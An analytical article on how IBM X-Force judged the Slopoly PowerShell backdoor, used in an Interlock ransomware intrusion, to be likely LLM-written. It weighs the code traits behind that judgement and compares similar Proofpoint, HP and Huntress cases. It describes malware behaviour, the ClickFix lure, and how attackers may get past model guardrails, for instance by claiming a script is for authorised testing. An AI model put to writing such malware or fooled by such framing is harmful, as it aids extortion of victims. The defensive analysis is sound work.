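# How IBM X-Force judged the Slopoly malware to be likely AI-generated

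## Slopoly and the ransomware attack in which it was found

Slopoly is malware that IBM's security team, X-Force, found on a victim's server during a ransomware attack in early 2026. It is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a machine, and is written in PowerShell, a scripting language that Windows administrators use to automate their work. Golo Mühr, who analyzes malware for X-Force, described it on 12 March 2026 in IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*. The report's central claim is that an established criminal group had used a new backdoor likely written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text and code on request.

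Mühr called the code "mediocre at best". The malware drew attention because of who was using it. It also raises a question of method, because X-Force inferred the likely use of an LLM from reading the script.

IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) describes X-Force as a team of hackers, responders, researchers and analysts. The hackers break into clients' systems by agreement to find weak points, the responders help clients prepare for and deal with attacks, and the analysts collect and interpret threat data. X-Force found Slopoly while responding to an attack, so it saw the script in place among the attackers' other tools. It could therefore learn much more about the attack than about how the attackers had made the script.

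### The group behind the attack

X-Force calls the group behind the attack Hive0163. IBM describes it as a set of shifting sub-groups that share private tools and make money by stealing data and extorting the owners. In a later report, IBM treats Hive0163 as another name for the Interlock ransomware group, active since September 2024. In the March report, IBM links the two a little less closely, warning that attacks with the group's tools may not always end in Interlock ransomware.

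The Interlock ransomware group was well known before Slopoly. In July 2025, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other US agencies issued a joint warning about it, *#StopRansomware* (2025). According to the warning, the group picks victims by opportunity and practises double extortion, copying a victim's data before encrypting it and then threatening to publish the copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Government Warns of Wide-Ranging Interlock Attacks* lists attacks on Kettering Health, a large healthcare provider in Ohio, and West Lothian council in Scotland among the 2025 incidents attributed to the group. Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations, had counted 51 Interlock attacks by July 2025, seven of them on the health sector. Its *Threat Actor Profile* (2026) still listed the group as active in August 2026 and describes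 it as closed, whereas many ransomware gangs rent their software out to others.

Hive0163 did not need an LLM to get a backdoor. According to IBM, the group's main framework already existed in PowerShell, PHP, C/C++, Java and JavaScript versions for Windows and Linux, and members of the group had probably written at least some of its private tools.

### The intrusion, step by step

The attack began with ClickFix, a trick that gets victims to infect their own computers. A web page shows a fake test to prove that the visitor is human. The page secretly copies a command to the visitor's clipboard, and the on-screen instructions tell the visitor to paste it into the Windows Run box and press Enter. The attackers don't need a software flaw, because the user starts the malicious script.

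In this case the pasted script installed NodeSnake, a small backdoor that runs on Node.js, a common platform for JavaScript programs. NodeSnake can run commands, download and start other programs, update itself and set itself to run again after a restart. The attackers used this first foothold to bring in InterlockRAT, a more capable JavaScript backdoor ("RAT" stands for remote access trojan) that can also route their traffic through the infected machine and open an interactive command line on it.

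Late in the attack, Hive0163 then used the backdoor it already had to install Slopoly. X-Force also found tools used in many ransomware cases, including AzCopy, a legitimate Microsoft program for moving data to cloud storage, and Advanced IP Scanner, which maps the machines on a network.

The last stage of the attack was Interlock ransomware. The Windows version used in this incident encrypts each file with a separate key, encrypts that key with a second one so that only the attackers can recover it, and leaves a ransom note in every folder it processes.

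### What Slopoly did

The script appears to be one half of a command-and-control (C2) framework, which an attacker uses to send orders from a server to infected machines. X-Force had the client, which runs on the victim's computer. The only part of the server IBM shows is a login page, which a scanning service and a user on X recorded while the site was up.

When the client started, it collected the computer's name and public internet address, the user's name, and whether the script was running with elevated privileges. It sent these to the server every 30 seconds as a "heartbeat", a signal that the machine was still reachable. Every 50 seconds it checked for a new command, ran any it found through the Windows command interpreter, and sent back the result. It also wrote a detailed log of its activity to the victim's disk. A scheduled task, a Windows feature for starting programs automatically,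 kept the client in place.

Slopoly has only a few abilities, fewer than NodeSnake, but it can run any command, which is enough for most purposes. Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, another X-Force reverse engineer, told the trade news site IT Brew that even a simple PowerShell backdoor can let an attacker steal data, download more malware and move across a network.

Hive0163 kept access to the server through Slopoly for more than a week. If the script ran without a break, it checked for commands about 12,000 times in seven days. X-Force could not recover any of the commands the attackers ran on the server during that time, nor did it recover the builder, the program that had probably produced this copy of Slopoly. X-Force's account of what the script could do is firm, but it had to infer what the group wanted from it.

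X-Force inferred that Hive0163 was testing Slopoly in a real attack, as a "live-fire exercise", because the group installed it late, when several other backdoors were already running in the victim's network. If an untested backdoor failed at the start of an attack, the group could lose its access, but a failure this late would do little harm because it had other ways in. IBM writes in the report's opening summary that the timing "could indicate" a trial, but calls a trial likely in the later analysis.

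The same facts also fit the explanation that Slopoly was a backup. AWS's *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls* describes a separate Interlock campaign that began in January 2026. The group used matching backdoors in JavaScript and Java, along with a commercial remote-desktop program, and the report explains the duplication as a way to keep access if defenders found one of them. A group with that habit might add another backdoor late in an attack without intending to test it. The missing commands could have helped show which explanation is right, since a few harmless test commands would look quite different from a week of theft. The two explanations could also both be true, and neither affects whether an LLM wrote the script.

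### Why a script is easier to read than a compiled program

Source code is the text programmers write, and some of it is there only for people. Comments are notes that the computer skips, and they usually explain what the next few lines are for. Programmers can also choose the names of variables (labelled stores for values) and functions (reusable blocks of instructions), as long as they use each name consistently. The program will behave the same way whether a value is called "server address" or "x7".

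Logging and error handling do run, but they help the people who maintain the software. Logging records what the program did and when, so that a developer can trace a fault later. Error handling sets out what happens when a step fails. If a server does not answer, for instance, the program can wait and try again instead of crashing. X-Force cited comments, variable names, logging and error handling among its reasons for suspecting that an LLM had generated the code.

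How much of this an investigator can see depends on whether the program is a script or compiled. A program called an interpreter runs a script directly from its source code, so the file on the victim's machine includes the comments and names unless the author stripped or scrambled them first. For a compiled program, the developer uses a compiler to translate the source code into instructions for the processor. This removes the comments and usually most of the names, although some names can survive if the developer leaves debugging information in the file. Log messages often remain because the program has to be able to write them out, and error handling affects the structure of the instructions. An analyst has to work backwards from those instructions and any text that remains.

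The attack used both a script, Slopoly, and a compiled Windows program, the Interlock encryptor. X-Force could read Slopoly much as its author left it, but could not look for comments in the encryptor because compiled files don't contain them. IBM notes that scripts may still contain obvious signs of an LLM, but that finding such signs in compiled malware is much more complex.

This also affects what analysts are likely to notice across many attacks. Anna Pham of the security company Huntress told IT Brew in March 2026 that she was seeing AI-assisted backdoors written as scripts, and that generative AI could not yet write complex malware in compiled languages such as Go and Rust. She attributed the difference to the amount of tuning such malware demands from the attacker. She may well have been right at the time, but analysts would also see mostly scripts if attackers were using LLMs for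 both kinds of program, because the signs of LLM use survive only in scripts.

A builder produces copies of malware with different settings filled in, so that its operator does not have to edit the code by hand for each victim. Slopoly's builder probably filled in a timestamp, a session number, the server's address and the intervals between signals. IBM adds that it may also have been able to give each copy different function names, which is normal for such tools. The file that X-Force read was therefore probably a template filled in by the builder, and an LLM could have written the template, the builder, both or neither.

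### Three questions about authorship, and one about the attackers

"AI-generated malware" sounds like a single claim, but it bundles together several that need different evidence.

X-Force judged it likely that a model wrote at least some of Slopoly's code. How much weight that judgement deserves depends on how often such judgements turn out to be right. X-Force had made a similar one in 2024, when it studied a group that spread malware by email. In *Hive0137 and AI-supplemented malware distribution*, Mühr and Fasulo concluded from the Russian comments and coding style of a Python script that an LLM had probably produced it. They then asked an LLM for a script that did the same job, and got code with similar comments. This showed that an LLM could produce something like the script, though a person might have done so too. The Slopoly report describes no such experiment.

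Coverage of Slopoly is inconsistent about how much of the code a model wrote. "AI-generated" suggests that the model wrote most of it, and "AI-assisted" that a person wrote it with some help. IBM mostly uses "AI-generated", but says one leftover function may be a result of "iterative LLM-assisted development". The news site The Hacker News called Slopoly suspected AI-generated malware at the start of its story and listed it with AI-assisted malware at the end. A finished script is poor evidence of how much a person contributed, because it may not show whether they used the output of a single request or spent days correcting and rearranging it.

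X-Force could not determine which model produced the script, and said only that the script's quality suggested a less advanced one. This inference is weak because quality depends on the request as well as the model, and a strong model given a brief, vague request may return something plain. Ramos-Beauchamp made a related point to IT Brew when she predicted that such scripts would improve both as models got better and as attackers got better at prompting them.

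An analyst can be confident that a model was involved and still have no idea which one, or how much a person changed afterwards.

Judging whether malware is AI-generated is separate from threat-actor attribution, which establishes which group carried out an attack. AWS tied the firewall campaign to Interlock because the ransom note, the negotiation website and the way the note gave each victim an identifying code all matched the group's known habits. It also estimated from the timing of the activity, with 75–80% confidence, that the attackers worked in the UTC+3 time zone. None of this evidence depends on whether a person or a model wrote the code. Similarly, X-Force could connect the Slopoly attack to Hive0163 through NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and the Interlock encryptor, and that connection would stand even if Slopoly turned out to be entirely human work.

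Analysts often link attacks by similarities in their code. IBM, for example, found strong overlaps between NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and two other malware families, and took them as a sign of a shared codebase or common developers. This method works because good tools used to take effort to write, so groups reused them. Mühr expects LLMs to weaken it. If attackers can have a new backdoor written for a single attack and then discard it, analysts will have less reused code to compare, and will face many similar-looking clients that they can't confidently trace to one developer.

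## The code traits X-Force cited

X-Force based its judgement on six traits of the script. IBM says four of them are typical of AI-generated software: extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurately named variables. The other two are an unused Jitter function and a comment describing the script as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". In the detailed analysis, IBM writes that the script "strongly suggests" an LLM developed it, which is firmer than the "likely" it uses elsewhere in the report.

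A trait is good evidence that a model wrote the code if models often produce it and people who write malware seldom do. By this standard, the "polymorphic" comment is the strongest evidence of the six, although it is weaker than X-Force suggests. The large number of comments comes second, followed by the log, the unused function, the variable names and the error handling. This order is partly a matter of judgement, because most of the measurements come from ordinary software.

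### The "polymorphic" comment

Polymorphic malware changes its code from copy to copy but keeps doing the same job. Antivirus programs often recognise a malicious file by a stretch of text or bytes that analysts have seen before, and malware that keeps changing has no fixed stretch for them to match. In the classic design, the malware encrypts most of itself with a new key each time it spreads and rewrites the short piece of code that decrypts the rest. Slopoly can't do this; X-Force found no advanced techniques in the script and no ability to modify its own code while it runs.

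IBM counts the comment as a "strong indicator" of an LLM and treats the gap between description and code as typical of AI-generated software. If an attacker asks for a polymorphic client, a model will probably call the script polymorphic because the request did, but writing polymorphic code is much harder. An attacker who did not check the code, or could not tell, would leave the description in place. Huntress attributed another PowerShell script with an inflated title to an LLM. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED".

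Human programmers also overstate what their code does. A programmer may describe a feature before writing the code and then never add it, or may copy the description along with someone else's script. Criminals who sell malware also have a reason to exaggerate its abilities, but that seems less likely here because Hive0163 keeps its tools private, so the author was writing for colleagues rather than customers.

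IBM's remarks about the builder suggest that the word "polymorphic" could be accurate. The builder may give each new client different settings and function names. Two such clients would look different but do the same thing, which is polymorphism in a loose sense. Security companies already use "server-side polymorphism" for malware that a server regenerates for each download, even though the malware never changes itself. If whoever wrote the template had the builder in mind, the comment fairly described the framework, and X-Force applied the wrong test (whether the script can change its own code while running).

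Two details count against this reading. The comment applies the word to the client, not the framework. X-Force also refers to one function as "Jitter", with a capital letter, which suggests that the builder left at least this function's name readable, if it could scramble names at all. X-Force has described only one copy of Slopoly. A second copy from another victim would help a great deal, because analysts could compare the two and see what the builder changed.

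If the builder reading is correct, the comment is weaker evidence but still useful. Someone left a formal title containing the words "C2" and "persistence" in a file meant for a victim's server, where only investigators were likely to read it. That would be odd for an experienced malware author writing by hand, but quite normal for a model asked to write a well-presented script. However, nobody seems to have measured how often models or malware authors overstate what their code does, so X-Force's best piece of evidence depends on its analysts' experience.

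### Extensive comments

Models learn to write code partly from tutorials and public projects, where comments are common, and their developers train them to give answers that users can follow. They therefore tend to add comments to scripts even when the user didn't ask for them.

Malware authors mostly have reasons not to comment their code. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. As a sign of AI generation, Kaye looks for comments that describe each function, often in the same format. She regards such comments as good practice in ordinary software but not something a malware author would write. She warned that some code with these features is not AI-generated.

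Kaye added that, as far as she knew, she had not taken apart any malware in her current job that was written entirely by AI. Her list comes from scripts that looked to her as if AI had written them. This is a common problem with such lists, because a mistaken sign can stay on the list for a long time if nobody confirms who wrote the scripts.

Controlled comparisons avoid this problem because the researchers know where each piece of code came from. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) collected 528 code samples for 31 security-related tasks, such as storing passwords. Nine models wrote 411 of the samples, and the other 117 came from answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The models' code had an average comment ratio of 0.17, about three times the 0.054 in the Stack Overflow code.

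This supports X-Force, but the comparison is skewed in its favor. People who answer questions on Stack Overflow often post a fragment and explain it in the surrounding text, so they have less need for comments in the code, while the models were instructed to write a complete solution. The study also included no malware and no PowerShell.

Comparing models with different human code can even reverse a result. In Rashidi's data, the models wrote about three and a half times as many lines as people did. But in *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset of solutions to programming problems, people wrote longer programs than the models. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), the models' functions were about half as long as human ones. X-Force did not rely on length, but the same caution applies to any trait that researchers have measured only in code unlike Slopoly.

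The content of the comments may matter more than their number. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) examines hard-to-read code and finds that human code more often has too little explanation and an inconsistent style. Model code more often has needless complexity and redundant comments, which repeat what the next line plainly does. A script full of redundant comments would therefore be better evidence of AI authorship than one whose comments explain difficult decisions. IBM calls Slopoly's comments "extensive" but does not say whether they are redundant.

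It also reports neither of the signs that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, sees most often. In Expel's *AI malware*, Walton describes unpacking malware and finding a script with many comments in Russian, or with many emojis in the comments. The absence of emojis is weak evidence against AI authorship, since plenty of model-written code has none. But emojis in the comments would have been harder to explain as a programmer's good habits.

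A human author could also have written the comments. Someone who had worked as a professional programmer might comment out of habit. Hive0163's sub-groups share tools, so a developer who expected colleagues to maintain the template would have reason to explain it. The author may also have started from published code, since security testers release attack tools and often document them well. Any of these comments would reach the victim's machine unless somebody removed them.

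It is not unusual for attackers to leave malicious scripts readable. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) gathered 830 malicious PowerShell scripts from malware collections and published testing tools. A detection program flagged only a quarter of them as obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to read, even though a single suspicious line was enough for a flag. Slopoly's comments may still be unusual, because a readable script can have few comments.

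Some people write a lot of comments. In *MultiAIGCD*, the median human program had one line of comments, but a few had extreme numbers. X-Force did not pick Slopoly at random, and an analyst who goes through enough malware will eventually find a heavily commented script that a person wrote.

### The log on the victim's disk

Slopoly kept a detailed log and rolled it over when the file reached one megabyte. Rolling over a log means setting aside or discarding the full file and starting a new one, so that the log can't fill the disk. Programmers do this routinely for software that runs unattended for months. A model trained on such software would likely add the same feature to any long-running script, including one whose operator would rather leave no records.

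The log is suspicious because it makes little sense as tradecraft. It records what the backdoor has done in a file on the victim's disk, which helps investigators. Error messages sent to the attackers' server would have been just as useful to the attackers and left less evidence behind.

However, a human developer could also have had good reason to include the log. X-Force itself thinks Hive0163 was testing Slopoly in a live attack, and a developer testing a new program wants a record of what went wrong. A local log is especially useful when the connection to the server might fail. The more likely it is that the attack was a test, the weaker the log is as evidence of who wrote the code.

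The wording of the log messages could have been further evidence of AI generation. Kaye told Zorz that she looks for log messages that share a similar structure and have the good spelling and grammar of a professional codebase. IBM describes the log as detailed but does not comment on its wording.

### The unused Jitter function

Jitter is random variation in the time between a backdoor's signals. A program that contacts the same server every 50 seconds produces a regular pattern in network records, which defenders can search for without knowing anything else about the malware. With 20 percent jitter, the program would wait between 40 and 60 seconds each time, and the pattern would be harder to see.

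Slopoly contains a jitter function but never uses it. This is consistent with the fixed intervals of 30 and 50 seconds that X-Force reports, since jitter is meant to vary such intervals.

IBM suggests that the function "may have been the result of iterative LLM-assisted development", in which a person asks a model for a script, tries it, and then asks for changes. The model might write a jitter function in an early version, then rewrite the main loop with a fixed delay after the person complains that the client keeps losing its connection. Nothing calls the old function any more, but neither the model nor the person deletes it. A model can also write a set of helper functions at the start and leave one of them unused. The readability study found redundant variables, a smaller version of the same fault, in model-written code.

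People often leave unused code behind too, for much the same reasons. A developer may have started on jitter and not finished it, copied the function from an older project, or switched it off during a test because regular signals are easier to follow. Hive0163's programmers knew about signal timing, since IBM lists commands for changing the interval between signals in both NodeSnake and InterlockRAT, the group's other backdoors. The builder, which filled in the intervals for each client, might also have had an option to turn jitter on. The function would then be used in some copies but not others.

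The unused function is therefore better evidence of how the code developed than of who wrote it. It suggests that the script went through more than one version or came from a template with functions the script didn't need. If a model was involved, it also suggests that a person went back to the model at least once, which fits "AI-assisted" as well as "AI-generated".

### Variable names and error handling

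Models tend to choose descriptive names. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' solutions to programming problems with solutions that people had submitted before 2020. The models tended to use longer function names, and most avoided variable names that were a single letter or ended in a number.

But human code is moving in the same direction. Xu and colleagues also examined more than 22,000 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers. In the Python code, the share of function names written as lower-case words joined by underscores, a style that models favour, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Some of these trends began before LLMs were common. A clear name is now weaker evidence of AI authorship than it was a few years ago, whether people are copying models, using them, or following the same conventions.

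Descriptive names are even weaker evidence of AI authorship in a PowerShell script. Microsoft gave the language's built-in commands plain verb-noun names, such as Get-Process, so anyone who learns PowerShell sees descriptive names from the start. IBM's phrase is "accurately named", and any competent programmer aims for accurate names.

Error handling is the least useful trait for telling whether a model wrote Slopoly, because any backdoor needs it. Slopoly contacted its server more than once a minute for over a week. Servers go offline and connections drop, so a client that stopped at the first failure would have been useless to the attackers. Rashidi found error handling in only 31% of the model samples and 8% of the human ones, but the human samples were mostly short fragments that did not have to keep running. An analyst can't conclude much from Slopoly's error handling without knowing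 whether it went beyond what the job required, for example by guarding against failures that could not happen.

These four general traits also tend to occur together. A person with professional habits would write comments, add logging, handle errors and choose clear names, so an analyst who has found three of the traits learns little from finding the fourth. Any probability estimate based on the traits has to account for this correlation.

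### Why the same signs may not last

If Slopoly had been a compiled program, it would have shown few of the "obvious giveaways" that IBM thinks scripts may still contain. Compiling removes comments, so X-Force would have lost its two best pieces of evidence, the comment about polymorphism and the number of comments. The compiler might also have removed Jitter, because compilers often drop functions that nothing calls.

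Attackers can also remove these signs from scripts. In *MultiAIGCD*, most programs had no comments when the models were told to leave them out. Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp of X-Force told IT Brew that the mediocrity of such malware is "likely temporary". She expects later scripts to have advanced obfuscation, settings that can change while the malware runs, and better ways to avoid detection. Obfuscation would usually remove comments and readable names, whoever wrote them. If she is right, analysts will increasingly see AI-written scripts with none of Slopoly's traits, so the absence of those traits won't indicate a human author.

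### Three inferences about the model

X-Force also argued, based on the variable names, that the model meant to write a malicious script and that any guardrails, "if present, were successfully circumvented". Guardrails are the training and filters a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

This argument holds only if the model chose the names. An attacker could have asked for a harmless-looking remote administration tool, which also checks in with a server and runs commands, and then renamed the variables. Most code editors can rename a variable throughout a file in one step. The names would then show the attacker's intent, and the model might never have seen them. X-Force had already used the names as evidence that a model wrote the script, so the argument about guardrails can be no stronger than that earlier judgement.

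The names also have to be unambiguous. IBM does not list the ones it means, but its example of the message that the client sends to its server refers to the infected computer as a "bot", the usual word for a machine under an attacker's control. Terms such as "C2" are harder to interpret, because security professionals also use them when they test a customer's defences with permission. An attacker may have told the model that the script was for such a test. Deceiving the model like this is one way to get round a guardrail, but the model would not have "intended" anything malicious.

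Any model used to write Slopoly may have had no guardrails to bypass. Pianese and colleagues found that small open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, can write working malicious PowerShell. IBM expects most attackers to rely on free, anonymous AI services or on models they run themselves. Readers who miss IBM's qualifier "if present" may conclude that Hive0163 defeated a commercial chatbot's protections, but X-Force has no evidence of that.

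The second inference, that the script's quality points to a less advanced model, is weak because quality also depends on the request. *Show and Tell* (2025), a paper on controlling code style through prompts, reviews research showing that style is separate from whether code works. Two programs can pass the same tests and still differ greatly in structure, length and documentation. An attacker might well ask even a highly capable model for a short, plain script, because a simple client is easier to check and to change between attacks.

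X-Force also judged the script mainly by its lack of advanced techniques, yet it reported that Slopoly was a fully functional backdoor that gave the attackers access for more than a week. The false description and the unused function are better signs of poor quality than simplicity, because nobody would ask for them. But a strong model can make such mistakes over a long series of changes, and a person editing its code can introduce them. It is plausible that a small model wrote the script, and Pianese and colleagues' results make this more plausible, but a large model could also have written it.

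X-Force's third conclusion, that it could not tell which model wrote the script, is the best supported of the three. Rashidi used a program to try to identify which of seven models wrote each sample. It was right 48% of the time, compared with 17% for always guessing the most common model. This task was easier than X-Force's because the program had many samples from each model and a short list that was sure to contain the right answer. X-Force had one script, no such list, and no way of knowing how much a person had changed.

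*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* helps to explain why it is hard to identify which model wrote a script. In every programming language it covers, code from one model was statistically closer to code from other models than to human code. Models largely share the traits that make a script look machine-written, so those traits don't help much in telling one model from another. Rashidi's program mostly confused models of the same family, and its errors were also related to model size. It may therefore be possible to learn something about the kind of model even when the exact one can't be identified. X-Force reports no comparison of that sort to support its remark about a less advanced model.

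X-Force had no records from the attackers' side, such as the prompt logs from named AI tools that Cisco's security team collected for *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026). Records like these would have made it much easier to tell whether Slopoly was AI-generated.

### What outsiders can check

X-Force published a screenshot of part of the script, with some details redacted. It also uploaded a redacted copy to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs and lets paying subscribers download them. IBM's report gives the file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so that other researchers can confirm they have the same file.

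Some malware reports offer less detail than X-Force's. G DATA (2026), a German antivirus company, describes receiving a supposedly malicious file with a link to an article analysing it. The file turned out to be clean. The article gave no hash, so G DATA's analysts could not check whether its author had examined the same file.

Someone with the Slopoly upload can count the comments, check whether they are redundant, read the log messages and look for code that never runs. They could also ask several models for a similar script and compare the results, as Mühr and Fasulo did with a different script in 2024. IBM does not say what it redacted from the upload, and because redacting a file changes its hash, the published hash will not match the original script or copies on other victims' machines. The upload also can't show what the builder would have changed from one copy to the next, which is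 the most important evidence for testing the "polymorphic" label.

No independent analysis of the sample appears to be public. The Hacker News (2026) repeated X-Force's list of traits and quoted Mühr, but did not examine the script. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, describes Slopoly in its *Hive0163* entry as an "AI-generated PowerShell backdoor", leaving out X-Force's "likely". The entry cites only IBM's report.

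## Other attack scripts judged by their comments: Proofpoint, HP and Huntress

Security companies had been judging scripts by their comments for two years before X-Force read Slopoly. An early example is Proofpoint's *Security Brief* on TA547, a criminal group that sent fake invoices to dozens of organisations in Germany in March 2024. When a victim opened the attached file, PowerShell ran a script from the attackers' server. The script unpacked Rhadamanthys, a program that steals information, and ran it in memory without saving it to disk.

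The email security company Proofpoint noticed that every component of the script TA547 used had a grammatically correct, "hyper specific" comment above it describing what the code did. Its analysts seldom saw such comments in code by attackers or ordinary programmers, and thought them typical of an LLM. But they said only that they suspected an LLM was involved. TA547 might have used one to write the script or to rewrite an existing script, or might have copied it from someone who had used one.

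Slopoly could also be an existing script that a model rewrote. Proofpoint notes that LLMs can help attackers understand other groups' methods and then reuse them. A model asked to explain a script will often return the same code with a comment over each part. If that happened here, a model wrote the comments, but a person may well have written the code. X-Force's two best pieces of evidence are both about comments, so they can't rule this out.

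Ilascu's *Malicious PowerShell script pushing malware looks AI-written* reports that Proofpoint's researchers had "high to medium confidence" that an LLM wrote the script, partly because of their own experiments with model-written code. Daniel Blackford, Proofpoint's director of threat research, told the news site BleepingComputer that developers' comments are usually cryptic or ungrammatical, whereas nearly every line of this script had a comment in perfect grammar. BleepingComputer then asked ChatGPT for a similar script and got one with similar comments and variable names.

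For SC Media's *AI-generated code potentially used in new Rhadamanthys campaign*, a reporter asked three chatbots for PowerShell scripts, and all three commented each section in detail. The reporter then ran these scripts and the code in Proofpoint's screenshot through two AI-content detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero. Both rated the chatbots' scripts mostly AI-written but the code in the screenshot mostly human-written.

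This is weak evidence for a human author, because it rests on one excerpt and on tools built mainly for prose. Still, it went against Proofpoint's judgment, and no other test in the case had much chance of doing so. A chatbot asked for a commented script will nearly always produce one, whoever wrote the original, so that result could hardly have counted against Proofpoint.

### HP and the French scripts

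HP's researchers were more confident about a set of scripts they found in June 2024. HP Wolf Security's *Threat Insights Report* (2024) describes a French email with a fake invoice attached. The attachment was a web page that asked for a password and decrypted a hidden archive. The archive contained a file in VBScript, an older Windows scripting language. The file started a chain of scripts that installed AsyncRAT, a free remote access trojan.

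The attacker had not obfuscated the VBScript file or a JavaScript file used later in the chain. Comments described what each line did, even in simple functions. HP Wolf Security thought it "highly likely" that the attacker had used generative AI, based on these comments, the scripts' structure and the choice of names. It argued that genuine comments are rare in malware because attackers want their code to be hard to understand. Unlike Proofpoint, it did not discuss any other explanation.

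In a press release, HP (2024) added that the functions and variables were named in the author's native language, and counted this as a strong indication of AI. SecurityWeek's *AI-Generated Malware Found in the Wild* identifies the language as French and calls it an unusual choice for malware. But this is the weakest of HP's clues. A chatbot usually answers in the language of the request, so French names are equally consistent with a French speaker using a chatbot or writing the script by hand.

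HP's researchers also had a model write a similar script, and its structure and comments were much the same. SecurityWeek reports that this made them confident that AI had written the attack script, though it was "not absolute proof", and that without the comments it would have been almost impossible to tell.

SecurityWeek suggests that the attacker left the comments in because they were a newcomer. Alex Holland of HP called the attack low-grade, since it needed few resources and the trojan was free. But HP also found that the attacker had implemented the attachment's encryption without any mistakes, which fits a newcomer less well. An AI model may have written that part too, but nobody has shown that it did.

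Inexperience is a poor explanation for Slopoly, given Hive0163's record, though the group's members may not have cared whether investigators read the script. Slopoly was also itself the backdoor, whereas the suspected AI-written scripts in both 2024 cases, TA547's and the French ones, only delivered existing malware.

### Do malware authors really leave out comments?

Proofpoint, HP and X-Force all relied on the idea that malware authors seldom write careful comments. In *The MalSource Dataset*, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) collected the source code of 456 pieces of malware from 1975 to 2016, before an LLM could have written any of it. The malware averaged about 17 lines of comments per 100 lines of code, with a median of about 11. One remote access trojan from 2014 had more lines of comments than of code. Nine ordinary programs, including the Apache web server, had between 10 and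 34 lines of comments per 100 lines of code, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference between these programs and the malware.

*MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar average, about 18, in a newer collection of 6,032 malware projects from GitHub. Both figures are close to the 0.17 that Rashidi measured in model-written code, although the studies may not have counted lines in the same way. An analyst judging by the number of comments alone could easily mistake some older malware for model-written code.

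These collections are an imperfect comparison for an attack script. Most of the 456 older samples are viruses, and many are in assembly language, which is so terse that programmers often need comments to follow their own work. People who put code on GitHub expect others to read it, and Li and colleagues warn that their sample is biased. Most importantly, both collections contain source code that authors kept, shared or leaked, while HP was writing about files sent to victims. An author may comment the working copy and remove the comments before an attack.

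Malware authors do write comments, though they may not usually send them to victims. Slopoly's builder could have copied a human developer's comments into the client automatically, so the comments are weaker evidence of AI generation than X-Force suggests.

The newer study also weakens two of X-Force's other signs of AI authorship, unused code and error handling. Li and colleagues found that dead code, which includes functions that nothing calls, like Slopoly's Jitter, was the second most common flaw in C and C++ malware. They also found that one of the three Windows functions malware used most from 2006 to 2015 tells a program why a step failed, so malware authors were handling errors long before they had language models to help them.

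### The "fully fixed" script

Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion on 3 June 2026, about three months after IBM's report on Slopoly. The attacker used stolen credentials to log in to a company's Windows server by remote desktop, and within minutes ran a PowerShell script to map Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores a company's records of users, computers and groups. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a legitimate program for copying files to cloud storage, and then a known tool for finding shared folders.

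Windows had logged the text of the script as it ran, and Huntress rebuilt the whole file from those logs. Huntress published the full script, while X-Force released only a redacted copy of Slopoly, so outsiders can check Huntress's reasoning more thoroughly than X-Force's.

The script first searched for a domain controller, a server that runs Active Directory. It had four ways of finding one, and if all four failed, it used a server name written into the code. It then saved lists of users, computers, groups and other records as spreadsheet files, made a formatted web page summarising the results, and packed everything into one archive. It also printed messages to the screen in cyan, green, red and yellow as it ran.

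The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" (AD stands for Active Directory). Huntress called it "undeniably" AI-generated in a report that Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* dates to 8 July. Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, used "almost certainly", which is easier to defend.

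Some of the signs that Huntress cites are stronger than others. The script has five methods for finding the domain controller. Huntress argues that a person would choose the best one or two, while a model prompted to make sure the script doesn't fail would add every method it could generate. An attacker who uses the same script on many networks would also want a fallback, but five methods is a lot for one person to write by hand.

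The web page is harder to judge. Huntress thinks a model probably added the page without being asked, because a thief has little use for an attractive report. But PowerShell has a built-in command for turning results into a web page, and administrators often use it when they audit their networks, so the script may have started as an administrator's tool, whether or not a model later changed it.

The coloured output is the weakest sign. The Huntress analyst admits to liking colourful output too. The attacker was also working over remote desktop and could have been watching the screen, so the colours may have had a use.

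The file name, Untitled1.ps1, is the default that Microsoft's PowerShell editor gives a new file. Paganini adds it as a sign that someone had copied the code from a chat window, but someone who typed the code could just as easily have kept the default name.

### The two scripts compared

The Huntress script has several of the same kinds of trait as Slopoly, but often in a more revealing form.

| Trait | Slopoly | The Huntress script |
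|---|---|---|
| Description of itself | "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client", an exaggeration on X-Force's reading | "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED" |
| Unneeded code | A jitter function that nothing calls | Five ways to find one server, and a formatted report |
| Error handling | Present, but IBM gives no details | Repeated blocks around the data collection |
| Messages to the user | A detailed log on the victim's disk | Coloured text on the screen |
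| Apparent purpose | Malicious, judging by the variable names | Could pass for an administrator's audit |
| Placeholder | None reported | An example server name |
| Company's wording | "Likely", "strongly suggests" | "Undeniably" |

Slopoly and the Huntress script differ most in their unneeded code. Slopoly has only the one function, whereas the Huntress script has far more, and most of it works. Repeated requests to a model might well produce such code, since the model could have added another method each time the attacker reported that the script could not find the server. IBM quotes nothing from Slopoly that suggests anyone had complained about an earlier version.

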